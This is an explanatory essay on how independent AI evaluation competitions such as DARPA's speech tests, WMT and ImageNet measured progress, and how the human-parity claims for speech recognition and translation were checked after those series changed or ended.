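# What happens to a field's shared measurement when independent competitions end

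## What is an open competition, and how did it become a neutral yardstick?

In artificial intelligence and computational science, an open competition is a test that an independent organiser runs and anyone can enter. The organiser sets a task, withholds the answers, scores every entry by the same rule and publishes the results. A competition repeated with a shared task becomes a challenge series, which lets outsiders follow a field's progress from one edition to the next. Speech recognition has had such series since the late 1980s. Translation, image recognition, protein structure prediction, computer chess, text search and face recognition have also had them.

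Some of these series have ended, and others continue without the strongest systems in their field. When a series ends, nobody gets a common score any more, but if a leading developer stays away from one that continues, everyone else still gets a score. The only gap is the missing system, which is often the one people most wanted to know about. If a developer refuses a test outright, outsiders at least know that somebody asked, which they can't tell from absence alone.

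### Who controls the test

A challenge series is one of several ways to score a system, and these differ mostly in who controls each step. A static benchmark is a fixed public test set that anyone can run at any time, with no organiser checking the result. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace the practice to the late 1980s, when graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online for other researchers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark of this general kind, none of which is a referee: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

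A self-reported score is a result that the system's maker produces and publishes, very often on a static benchmark. In an organiser-run test, the organiser operates the system, whether or not its maker has entered. An audit checks one system or company against a standard, usually on terms agreed with the party being audited. It doesn't require competing systems or companies, and the findings may stay private.

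| | Who chooses the test | Who runs the system | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge series | Organiser | Usually the entrant | Organiser, for all entries |
| Organiser-run test | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
| Static benchmark | Its creator, once | Anyone | Whoever ran it |
| Self-reported score | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Audit | Auditor, client or regulator | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

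A series depends above all on its hidden test, a set of items whose answers entrants cannot see before they submit. Blind prediction is a stricter version in which the answer is unpublished, or not yet known to anyone, when entries are due. Price remarked in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, an account of a 1990 speech test, that developers can eventually make a system handle any finite set of evaluation sentences. Answers are hidden because a good score on sentences the developer has already studied is weak evidence of how the system will handle new ones.

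Three problems can also make test results less useful. Saturation occurs when the top systems score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or their answers. Selective reporting means publishing only some of the systems, attempts or tests that were run, which can mislead even when every published figure is correct. All three can affect human parity claims, which are statements that a system performs a defined task as well as people do.

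A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models it did not build. Pre-release access is a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it.

### One round

The speech recognition test of November 1993 is a good example because its planners wrote down their reasons. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored it. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes the design (CSR stands for continuous speech recognition).

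Entrants had to transcribe dictated news stories, mostly *Wall Street Journal* articles read aloud. One version of the main test let them train their systems on any data they liked. A second, compulsory version limited them to about 62 hours of recorded speech and gave them all the same language model, a table of statistics about which words tend to follow which. Because the speech data and language model were the same for everyone in the second version, differences in scores had to come largely from how well each system modelled sound.

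The test used new recordings, typically of ten speakers reading 20 to 40 sentences each, and every group had to process them within a set period. By then the DARPA tests had settled on dividing data into three parts, which Doddington calls standard in *CSR Corpus Development*. One part was for training a system, another for tuning it, and the third only for the formal evaluation.

Scoring in speech recognition works by aligning the system's transcript with a reference transcript and counting three kinds of error. If *S* is the number of words the system got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the reference, then

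word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

A system that gets one word wrong, drops one and adds one in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 30%. The measure is crude, since a missing "the" counts as much as a missing "not", but a program can compute it. Price preferred a program because people who score by hand get tired and may nudge the data "wittingly or unwittingly".

At the end, the organiser publishes all the entries, including the poor ones, and the entrants meet at a workshop to explain what they built. Without the workshop, the entrants who lost would not learn why. Eleven research groups took part in 1993.

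### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's answer

The arrangement grew out of a collapse in funding. John Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences whose report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter on speech recognition that may have done even more damage. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, tells the story from the perspective of the researchers who lost funding.

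Pierce accused the field of attracting money by glamour and deceit, but he made a better point about its method. He thought the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody could build on the result. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He concluded that engineers should wait for the science.

Jelinek's group at IBM, which began work in 1972, found another way to turn the experience into an experiment by comparing algorithms on stable training and test material, using a fixed metric that a machine could calculate. According to Liberman, Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, adopted this company practice and made the research groups compete as well as the algorithms. The result is the common task method, which many writers call the Common Task Framework. It organises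 research around a shared task, shared training data, a hidden test and an agreed automatic score.

It is not quite settled who first thought of the competition. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, credit another DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, with proposing it in 1985, and Wayne with organising the first one in 1987. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, cites a draft on performance evaluation from the agency's computing programme dated 6 December 1985. The draft lends some support to the earlier date because it shows that planning was under way before Wayne's programme began, but it does not show whose idea the competition was.

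Two teams entered in March 1987. Carnegie Mellon University brought a system built on hand-written rules, and the firm BBN brought a hidden Markov model, a statistical system that estimates from data how likely each sequence of sounds and words is. According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had previously dismissed as "dumb engineering", won clearly.

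Liberman thinks the agency first used the method mainly to persuade sceptics that its new programme would avoid glamour and deceit, and he has elsewhere described the method's beginnings as insurance against fraud. Researchers disliked the method. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) repeats one complaint, that it felt like being back in first grade, where somebody tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over.

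Researchers changed their minds mostly because the shared tasks were convenient. A newcomer no longer had to invent a problem and collect data before starting work. Groups working on the same task could quickly understand one another's results, and Liberman came to regard faster communication and lower barriers to entry as perhaps the most important effects. Funders got error rates that fell every year, which helped to justify decades of spending before anyone had a product to show. Orr and Kang add that researchers who had resented the official tests began to test themselves every hour on data they had set aside, and that some laboratories joined without any DARPA money.

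The statistician David Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, explains more generally why this works. He reduces the method to a public training dataset, enrolled competitors, and a scoring referee who keeps the test data hidden and reports results automatically. Competitors can then put all their effort into lowering the error. Judging is quick and unemotional, so many people can work on the same problem without first agreeing on a theory of it. A winning prediction rule has already performed well on unseen data, which brings it close to practical use.

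Liberman's account is persuasive, but he is an insider who went on to direct the consortium that distributes much of the shared data. Nobody ran a second speech programme without common tests, so the faster computers and larger collections of recordings that arrived in the same decades could also explain some of the progress. Still, the result of 1987 and 1988 is hard to dismiss as hindsight, because two schools had argued about statistics for years and a shared test shifted the argument in about twelve months.

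### Neutral towards whom?

Donoho's referee is an ideal that the first DARPA test did not really meet. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, selected the test material, but according to Pallett's procedures, each contractor scored its own output with its own software. The test sentences came from a set of 2,200 that BBN, one of the two entrants, had written. Both entrants had the whole set in advance, so only the recordings were new to them, and in some cases they had adapted their grammars to the sentences.

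The entrants also influenced smaller details of the test. Carnegie Mellon preferred sentences that a speaker could read in under six seconds, so the organisers excluded longer ones from the live part of the test. The original plan called for 1,200 test utterances in each of two categories, but the number fell to 100 after discussions among three research groups, the Bureau and DARPA. The rules prohibited optimising a system through repeated use of the test sentences, but the exceptions were so broad that Pallett conceded they amounted to training on the test.

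Two contractors and a standards office were working out how to do something new, and they documented the compromises with some care. None of this suggests cheating, but the compromises do mean that the neutral referee came later. By 1990, Price could describe standard scoring software and a protocol that NIST coordinated.

Even then the entrants helped to write the rules. The committee that planned the next generation of speech tests had twelve members, one from NIST and most of the others from laboratories that built speech systems. Doddington, who chaired it, reports that the members could not agree on a single set of conditions for a trial run in February 1992. Some wanted no limits on training data, because using more data was a legitimate way to improve. Others wanted everyone to use the same data, because otherwise nobody could tell what had caused an improvement. Both arguments were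 valid, and each option would have favoured different laboratories. The 1993 test therefore included both versions.

The choice of metric affects which strengths a competition can measure. The 1990 test used spoken questions about air travel, and its organisers needed one correct database answer for each, so they left out questions that depended on an earlier one and vague questions with no single answer. Price acknowledged that the common evaluation ignored all interactive aspects of the systems. This meant that a laboratory whose strength was handling conversation could not demonstrate it in the test.

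Koch and Peterson make the broadest version of this complaint. DARPA chose the problems, divided them into tasks and defined success as predictive accuracy. Researchers had previously cared about other things too, such as whether anyone could explain a system's decisions, or how little data it needed. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced learning curves, which plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and so showed which methods learned from few of them. Once publication depended on beating the best existing score, the safest career move was to adjust the winning method slightly. They argue that the result was an "epistemic monoculture", a field with one approach (ever-larger neural networks) and one value (predictive accuracy).

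Koch and Peterson's quantitative evidence comes from about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks grew sharply in 2013, just after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, while work on rival methods stayed roughly level in a fast-growing field. The cause of this narrowing is less clear than its timing. By their own account, benchmarks had dominated since the late 1980s, yet decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks flourished side by side for some 25 years. They say peer review and theory still had some influence in those years, and no method could yet get far ahead by using more computing power. Benchmarks may therefore have been necessary for the narrowing, but they were not sufficient.

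Orr and Kang describe open competitions as sport, by which they mean competition for recognition under standard rules. Standard court lines make a basketball win in Toronto comparable with one in New Orleans, and a benchmark dataset makes the results of different algorithms comparable in the same way. The dataset also defines what counts as winning. Their best example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people took part. A team passed that target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the combined system. The engineering cost too much, and the company had moved into streaming, where it could see what people watched and cared less about their star ratings.

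The scoring in that contest was sound, and the winning entry did predict ratings better. But better predictions were worth less to the organiser three years after it set the task, and even a carefully run hidden test can't prevent that.

Defenders of shared tasks reply that unfashionable ideas fared worse without them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma once attached to neural networks and argues that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to overcome it. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years. The hidden Markov models of 1987 fit the same pattern. These cases partly answer the charge of conservatism, because in both, results on a common test forced a field to take seriously a method that its leading people had looked down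 on. They are a weaker answer for methods whose advantages the score doesn't measure.

Critics also question whether benchmarks are reliable. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas, not scores, should be the unit of value in machine learning, cites findings that the ranking of methods often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt takes this concern seriously but still defends benchmarks. Machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians wanted them kept locked away. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", since ImageNet continued to support real improvements for years under heavy competitive pressure. His defence concerns whether scores track progress on the task, so Koch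 and Peterson could accept all of it and still object to the task itself.

So open competitions are neutral only in a limited sense. A well-run series treats entrants alike under rules published beforehand, but its choice of what to measure usually reflects the priorities of whoever funds it. That matters little to someone who wants to know which of six systems transcribes speech best, but it makes the results a poor guide to whether speech research is going in the right direction.

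### The jobs a series does

A competition series serves several purposes at once, and another kind of test may serve only some of them. A static benchmark, for example, is excellent for letting newcomers in but poor for checking a company's claims about its own product. When a series ends, it makes sense to ask separately whether each purpose is still being served.

An open competition compares systems, which requires more than a common test set. In the optional parts of the 1993 evaluation, each group chose its own settings, and Kubala and colleagues warned readers not to compare groups' figures without knowing the details. Only the compulsory test with fixed training data allowed a direct comparison.

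Shared test data lets researchers check each other's claims. The clearest example predates DARPA's programme. In the early 1960s, two Bell Laboratories researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and put them on punch cards. Orr and Kang recount that the inventors of one recognition method had reported 78.4% accuracy, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method and ran it on their own characters, it reached 19.6%. The original figure may still have been correct, since some handwriting is harder to read, but it did not carry over to the new data, and until then nobody had been able to find that out.

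An open competition records failures. The 1987 rules counted every input sentence in the denominator, including those a system could not parse, so an entrant could not raise its score by skipping the hard ones. Publishing all entries likewise keeps weak systems on the record. Even a test that nobody enters can be informative. In 1993, one of the nine optional tests asked for transcription of articles from a different newspaper, the *San Jose Mercury*, and no group attempted it.

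An open competition spreads methods. DARPA required entrants to share how their systems worked, and Kubala and colleagues credit the early speech tests with helping laboratories around the world adopt new techniques quickly. Scores alone would not have done this, because competitors need to know what an idea was as well as that it worked.

An open competition also admits outsiders, although this came gradually. The 1987 test was hardly open, since its only two participants were both DARPA contractors. By 1993 the organisers were offering a smaller version of the main test, with a 5,000-word vocabulary and about 12 hours of training speech, for groups that could not yet handle the full one.

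## How were claims of human parity checked in speech recognition and in translation?

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. In March 2018 it announced that another of its systems translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Microsoft based both claims on test material from independent competitions, and other researchers published a rebuttal of each about five months later. But the official speech tests had stopped years before the first claim, while the translation contest was still running every year, so comparing the two cases gives some idea of what an ongoing contest adds.

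### How the speech tests ended

After the dictated news stories of 1993, NIST moved to broadcast news and then to telephone conversations, in which people hesitate, correct themselves and leave sentences unfinished. Its 2000 telephone test had a Switchboard part, in which strangers discussed an assigned topic, and a CallHome part, in which friends and relatives talked about whatever they liked. Each part had 40 speakers and a little over 21,000 words.

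Cambridge University reached a word error rate of 19.3% in 2000, and IBM won the 2004 round with 15.2%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports both figures, along with an estimate of about 4% for people. The two rounds used different recordings, so the difference between their error rates shows only roughly how much systems improved in those four years.

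By 2004 the telephone tests were part of a broader series. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the series began in April 2002 and included tests on broadcast news, telephone calls and meetings. The later rounds concentrated on meetings, which are harder because several people may talk at once, some way from the microphone. *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, 2007) describes the fifth meeting test, in which systems had to transcribe the words, work out who spoke when, or do both together.

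The last round was in 2009, and NIST apparently did not announce that it was the last. In October 2012, NIST still had a page online saying the series "continues to this day". NIST tested speech recognition again through OpenASR in 2020 and 2021, but on languages with little recorded data, not on English conversation.

The old test sets remained available after the series ended. Any laboratory could obtain the recordings and the correct transcripts, run its own system and compute the score with NIST's software. So the hidden test had become a static benchmark, and nobody was responsible for replacing it when it was no longer useful.

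### How accurate is a human transcriber?

Microsoft's researchers needed a human error rate to compare with their system's. The usual figure was 4%, but *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the only source they found for it was a reference to a "personal communication". They therefore measured human performance themselves on the NIST test of 2000.

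Every week, Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company, where one person typed a transcript from scratch and a second person corrected it. One week its researchers added the NIST recordings to the batch without comment, so the transcribers worked as usual. They heard the same short audio segments that the machine processed.

In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM, which had its own competing system, thought the resulting Switchboard figure looked high. They commissioned a second measurement from the transcription company Appen. Three experienced transcribers, all native speakers of US English, learned the conventions behind the official transcripts and worked independently. Their first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked the results.

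| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best transcriber, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's margin over its transcribers on the Switchboard part, a tenth of a percentage point, comes to about 21 words.

IBM's comparison used the best of three people, which favours the humans. Even after checking, the weakest of the three had an error rate of 5.6% on Switchboard, slightly worse than IBM's machine, so parity on that half of the test depended on which transcriber the machine was compared with. On CallHome, even the worst unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7%, well below those of both machines. Saon and colleagues attributed the gap between IBM's and Microsoft's human error rates on CallHome to missing words, since IBM's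 best transcriber left out far fewer than Microsoft's had.

Both companies measured human performance correctly, but under different conditions. Microsoft measured the accuracy a customer gets from an ordinary transcription service, while IBM measured what careful people can achieve when they know they are being tested. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on another NIST test, in which very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%. If human error rates can vary by a factor of two, a claim of "human parity" doesn't mean much without details of who the transcribers were and how long they had.

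*Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) combined what its researchers considered the two companies' best practices and applied them to Arabic. People still outperformed the machine by about 3.5 percentage points on average. The researchers were on neither side of the English dispute, so their result is a useful check, though it doesn't settle that dispute.

### The trouble with an old test set

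The IBM team also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part appeared in the data that laboratories used for training, some of them in as many as eight other conversations. Modern systems are very good at memorising how particular people talk, so this is a mild form of contamination, even though the test conversations themselves were not in the training data. The human transcribers presumably had no such advantage.

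Saon and colleagues also tested their models on four sets of telephone recordings from 2002 to 2004, which had not been used for more than a decade, to guard against tuning to the 2000 test. One component model had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard, 9.6 to 10.7% on the four later sets, and 12.7% on CallHome. The recordings differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't directly measure memorisation. Still, the headline parity claims were about Switchboard, the one of the six sets on which machines did best.

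An active organiser could have dealt with this by recording new people. Without one, researchers kept testing on the same 40 speakers, and in August 2017 Microsoft reported a Switchboard error rate of 5.1%, equal to that of the best human transcriber IBM had tested. By then, mistakes in the official transcripts were limiting how well the test could measure accuracy. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected those mistakes, departed from the official scoring rules in some respects, and brought the record for a research system down to 2.3%. Those changes lowered the error rate by far more than the few tenths of a point over which Microsoft and IBM had disagreed.

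### Commercial systems on real calls

A parity claim on Switchboard also did not show how well products would transcribe calls not recorded for research. In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues tested three commercial systems on 50 call-centre conversations about travel bookings, insurance, finance and telecommunications. The calls contained 2.2 hours of speech, which two professionals transcribed.

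The three systems had error rates of 16.5, 17.9 and 19.2%. On the Switchboard part of the old NIST test, their error rates were between 10.2 and 11.6%, about twice the best published figure of 5%. The researchers offer two reasons for the gap. Laboratories usually gave their systems recordings already cut into stretches of speech, whereas the commercial systems had to detect the speech in five-minute chunks. Laboratories could also tune their language models to Switchboard conversations, while a commercial product has to handle any subject.

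On CallHome, the harder half of the twenty-year-old test, the three systems scored 15.9, 17.7 and 18.6%, each within a percentage point of its score on the real customer calls. IBM's transcribers had clearly beaten the machines on this half. The CallHome results gave a fairer idea of the state of the technology than the Switchboard figure did, and they deserved more attention than they got.

This study should be read with caution because most of its authors worked for Avaya, which sells call-centre technology, and for legal reasons they could neither release the recordings nor name the systems. As a result, nobody can repeat the test, and readers can't tell whether Microsoft's product was one of the three. The study is a poor substitute for NIST's independent measurement, but it was more informative about real calls than another Switchboard record would have been.

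Speech recognition kept some open competition. The academic CHiME challenges use recordings from noisy places such as dinner parties. Szymański and colleagues cite error rates of 46 to 73% on one challenge, when the lowest error rates on recorded audiobooks were 2 to 4%. For everyday comparisons, people now use leaderboards such as Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, which runs many systems with the same code, or comparisons of commercial services by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

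The Open ASR Leaderboard restores the common scoring that NIST used to provide, and its results still depend heavily on the type of recording. In mid-2025 a leading entry, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, had an error rate of about 1.6% on clean audiobook recordings and about 10% on meetings. But the leaderboard's main tests have relied on public recordings, which developers can study or train on, so it standardizes scoring but does less to ensure that the test recordings are new to the systems.

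### How WMT tests systems that never entered

Translation also lost an official evaluation series, NIST's OpenMT, which began in 2001 with DARPA funding and focused on translating Arabic and Chinese into English. The evaluations relied heavily on BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Google's first-place results in 2005 considerably improved the reputation of statistical translation. The last round took place in 2015, but by then researchers had another contest to enter.

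That contest is WMT, which began as an academic workshop in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers collect recent texts, give entrants a short time to translate them, and publish the translations with the scores. In 2017 they added Chinese-to-English translation.

WMT's official rankings have long relied on human judges. In 2018 the judges scored each translation from 0 to 100, and the organisers grouped systems whose average scores they couldn't reliably tell apart. For most languages, judges now use Error Span Annotation, in which they mark the faulty parts of a translation, rate how serious each fault is, and then give an overall score.

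Human judgement is expensive, but automatic scores can be misleading. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, while human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. This may be because developers can tune their systems with the same automatic measures that are later used to score them.

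WMT's organisers also collect translations from systems whose makers haven't entered, which a contest with voluntary entry needn't do. This amounts to an organiser-run test inside a challenge series. In 2025 the contest covered 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 added by the organisers. Those 24 were 20 large language models, an older translation model and three online translation services.

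To make the comparison fair, the organisers gave every language model the same instruction and asked it to translate a whole document at once. If a translation lost the paragraph breaks, they split the text and tried again. A developer whose model did badly could still object to two of their choices. The organisers concede that a generic instruction may disadvantage models built to expect particular wording. They also let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length before answering but turned that mode off for one of the Chinese models, to avoid errors when collecting the translations.

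The fees Kocmi and colleagues list for 14 of the language models add up to only about $411 for the main test, including $251 for Gemini. Gemini was the best system overall, in the top group for 14 language pairs, but it was included only because the organisers collected its translations themselves. If they had waited for entries, a weaker system would have ranked first in 2025.

The organisers can test only the models they can access, which excludes unreleased ones. They also hide the names of the three online services, so customers can't use the results to decide which one to buy. Some organisers work for Google, Microsoft and Cohere, which are among the companies they test, and one of the automatic judges in 2025 was a Cohere model that also competed. Human judges made the final rankings, which helps, but the contest is independent only in the sense that no single developer controls the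 result.

### The Chinese–English claim of 2018

Microsoft tested its translation system on WMT's Chinese–English news from 2017, outside the contest. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give a machine's translations and the scores they give human ones. Bilingual crowd workers scored sentences individually against the Chinese originals, and their scores for the best machine translations did not differ significantly from their scores for a new set of professional translations.

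Microsoft then published both the machine and the human translations, so anyone who doubted the result could show the same sentences to different judges. Two groups of academics did so in August 2018.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that judging sentences one at a time hides the machine's mistakes. A sentence can look fine by itself but use a different name for a company than the previous sentence did, or refer to a woman as "he". They asked professional translators to compare a human and a machine translation of the same text, without saying which was which. Some translators saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. The translators also saw the Chinese original when judging accuracy, but only the English when judging fluency.

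| Which translation did the judges prefer? | Machine | Neither | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 28% | 50% |

Professional translators had no statistically significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, so Microsoft's finding held up on this point. When they saw whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translation. Each row of the table contains only about 200 judgements, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the change in the direction of their preference is hard to dismiss.

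People usually cite this study for its point about documents, but its fluency results showed that professionals preferred the human English even when they judged one sentence at a time. Context can't explain that preference, so the choice of judges and the form of the question must also have mattered.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different flaw in the test set. About half of the "Chinese" source texts were English articles that had been translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and to follow the original closely, which makes it easier to translate back into English. Judges rated the human translations significantly higher than Microsoft's on texts originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on texts originally written in English. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human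 and machine translations than other bilingual judges did.

The second flaw came from WMT, whose organisers had for years built test sets by mixing texts from both languages, partly so they could use the same material for both directions of translation. This did little harm while machines were plainly worse than people, but when the two were close, it could determine whether machines were judged to have reached parity.

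### The contest's own parity claims

The live contest at WMT did not prevent premature claims of human parity in translation. In 2018, its judges rated an English–Czech system from Charles University significantly above the human translations. WMT's 2019 results included claims of parity or better for three language directions.

Toral checked those three claims in 2020. He argued that the judges still saw too little context and often had limited experience of translation, and that some had compared the machine's output with a human translation instead of the original text. He repeated the evaluation with these problems in mind and rejected every claim except parity from English to German.

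WMT's next contest, in 2020, had similar problems. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports a very large study in which professional translators, with access to whole documents, marked every error in translations from that contest. Their ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The paper attributes "erroneous claims" of human parity to poor human evaluation and calls for more care, particularly in shared tasks.

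WMT didn't prevent Microsoft's 2018 mistake and repeated parts of it, but its organisers could improve the test in each new round. From 2019 they used only texts originally written in the source language, and they began to show many judges the surrounding document. By 2025 the test consisted of whole documents, and professional annotators did the judging. Kocmi and colleagues cite both Toral and Läubli to explain why they avoid translated source texts.

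The published outputs also remain useful long after a round ends. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) has experts re-evaluate the human translation and the seven best systems from the English–Russian part of WMT's 2024 contest, 3,976 translated passages in all. Researchers could do the same with the speech systems of 2016 only if their makers had kept and released the transcripts.

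### Parity in the 2025 and 2026 rounds

In WMT's 2025 results, whether machines matched human translators depended on the language pair. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. They were alone at the top from English to Japanese and from English to Icelandic, where they scored 20 points higher than Gemini on a 100-point scale. From English to Serbian, the human translation was in the fourth group.

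Whether a machine has reached human parity also depends on which humans it is compared with, as in the argument over Switchboard. Different sponsors paid for the translations in different languages and used different agencies, so some of the variation probably reflects who did the work. The organisers had also picked news, speech and social media texts that looked hard for machines. A machine that beats one agency's translation has matched professional work, but not necessarily the work of a good translator with enough time.

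The contest grew in some respects in 2026. WMT (2026) listed 23 translation directions, including English into Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, and planned to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones. It also withheld preliminary automatic rankings, which was sensible after what had happened with Shy-hunyuan-MT. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that covered all 23 directions. Judges scored several translations of the same text side by side, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes.

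The 2026 contest lost much of its ability to test human parity. The announcement said that many language pairs would have no human translation and encouraged translators to edit machine output for the rest. For the related task on automatic scoring, which used the same data, WMT (2026) stated that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected. Comparing a system with such a reference can show whether it matches an edited machine translation, but not whether it matches a person working from the original.

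Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) tried to produce reference translations by machine for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic measures to choose the best translation of each. Their first selection method chose 154 translations that a language detector flagged as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, but most of the others were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task required Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The automatic measures had rated these above correct translations.

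The team fixed that fault and entered the result in the contest, where human judges evaluated 48 systems. Its references scored about as well as the strongest systems when the method had kept a translation from a frontier model, and up to 17 points lower when it hadn't. This is a reasonable way to get reference translations cheaply, but using them as a stand-in for human quality is circular, because they are only as good as the best machine available at the time.

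WMT also planned to collect fewer proprietary models like Gemini, which came top in 2025, and more models with downloadable weights in 2026, except in a few language pairs. The announcement gives no reason. The fees in 2025 were too small to be much of an obstacle, but every extra system also needs human judges, who cost a good deal more.

### Did the live contest make the difference?

The speech and translation claims were each answered after five months, so WMT can't be credited with a faster correction. IBM answered Microsoft's speech claim in March 2017, and the two academic groups answered the translation claim in August 2018.

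None of the rebuttals required a new contest round, either. IBM used the old NIST recordings, the official transcripts and four paid transcribers. The academics used Microsoft's published translations and professional judges. In 2018, released outputs and motivated critics were enough to challenge the claim, and WMT's next official results played no part in the argument.

The WMT contest may still have helped indirectly. It had supplied the test texts, and its yearly meetings had kept together a community of academics who knew where evaluations go wrong. Toral and his colleagues presented their rebuttal at WMT's 2018 conference. In speech recognition, the rebuttal came from IBM, a direct competitor, in the same paper where it announced its own new record. The numbers look sound, but a field that has to rely on rivals for corrections will get them only when a rival has something to gain.

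Microsoft's decision to release its translations also mattered. If it had published only the average scores, critics could have tried its public translation service but couldn't have been sure it was the same system. They would have needed someone to obtain translations from the system itself, and WMT's organisers can do that only when a system is publicly available.

The two fields differed more in what happened after the rebuttals. WMT's organisers could change the texts, judges and instructions for everybody at once, and did so over the next few years. In speech recognition, it was publicly known that 36 of the 40 test speakers were in the training data, but no organiser was responsible for recording 40 new speakers, and laboratories kept reporting results on the old set.

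## What happened to measurement in image recognition after the ImageNet contest ended?

Image recognition's main contest, ImageNet, ended in 2017 after eight yearly rounds. As in speech recognition, laboratories kept reporting results on the old test images. But researchers later built a second test set by the same method and relabelled the original, which makes it possible to see how much the old scores still meant.

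### PASCAL VOC and ImageNet

A European research network organised the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (PASCAL VOC), which ran from 2005 to 2012. Entrants had to say whether a photograph contained any of 20 kinds of object, such as a bus, a sofa or a sheep, and harder tasks required them to mark where the object was. By 2012 the dataset had 21,738 images.

The organisers of the Pascal challenge released the labels for the test images in 2007, then saw some evidence that researchers were choosing their systems' settings by looking at test results, as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues recall in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. From 2008 the organisers kept the test labels secret, and entrants sent their predictions to a server that computed the scores. Running the entrants' software would have been safer still, but the organisers thought it could cost far too much. From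 2009 they added new photographs every year and kept the old ones, so they could limit tuning to familiar images and still measure progress on the earlier set.

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge copied much of this design on a far larger scale. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a main task with 1,000 categories, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and a validation set of another 50,000 for tuning. The organisers tested entries on a further 100,000 images (150,000 in 2010), whose labels they kept secret.

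Each image had one official label, although many photographs showed several things. The contest allowed five answers per image so that a system would not be penalised for naming another object in the picture. A system's top-5 error is the share of images for which none of its five answers matches the label. Most papers today report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the system's first answer matches.

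| Year | Entries | Winner's top-5 error |
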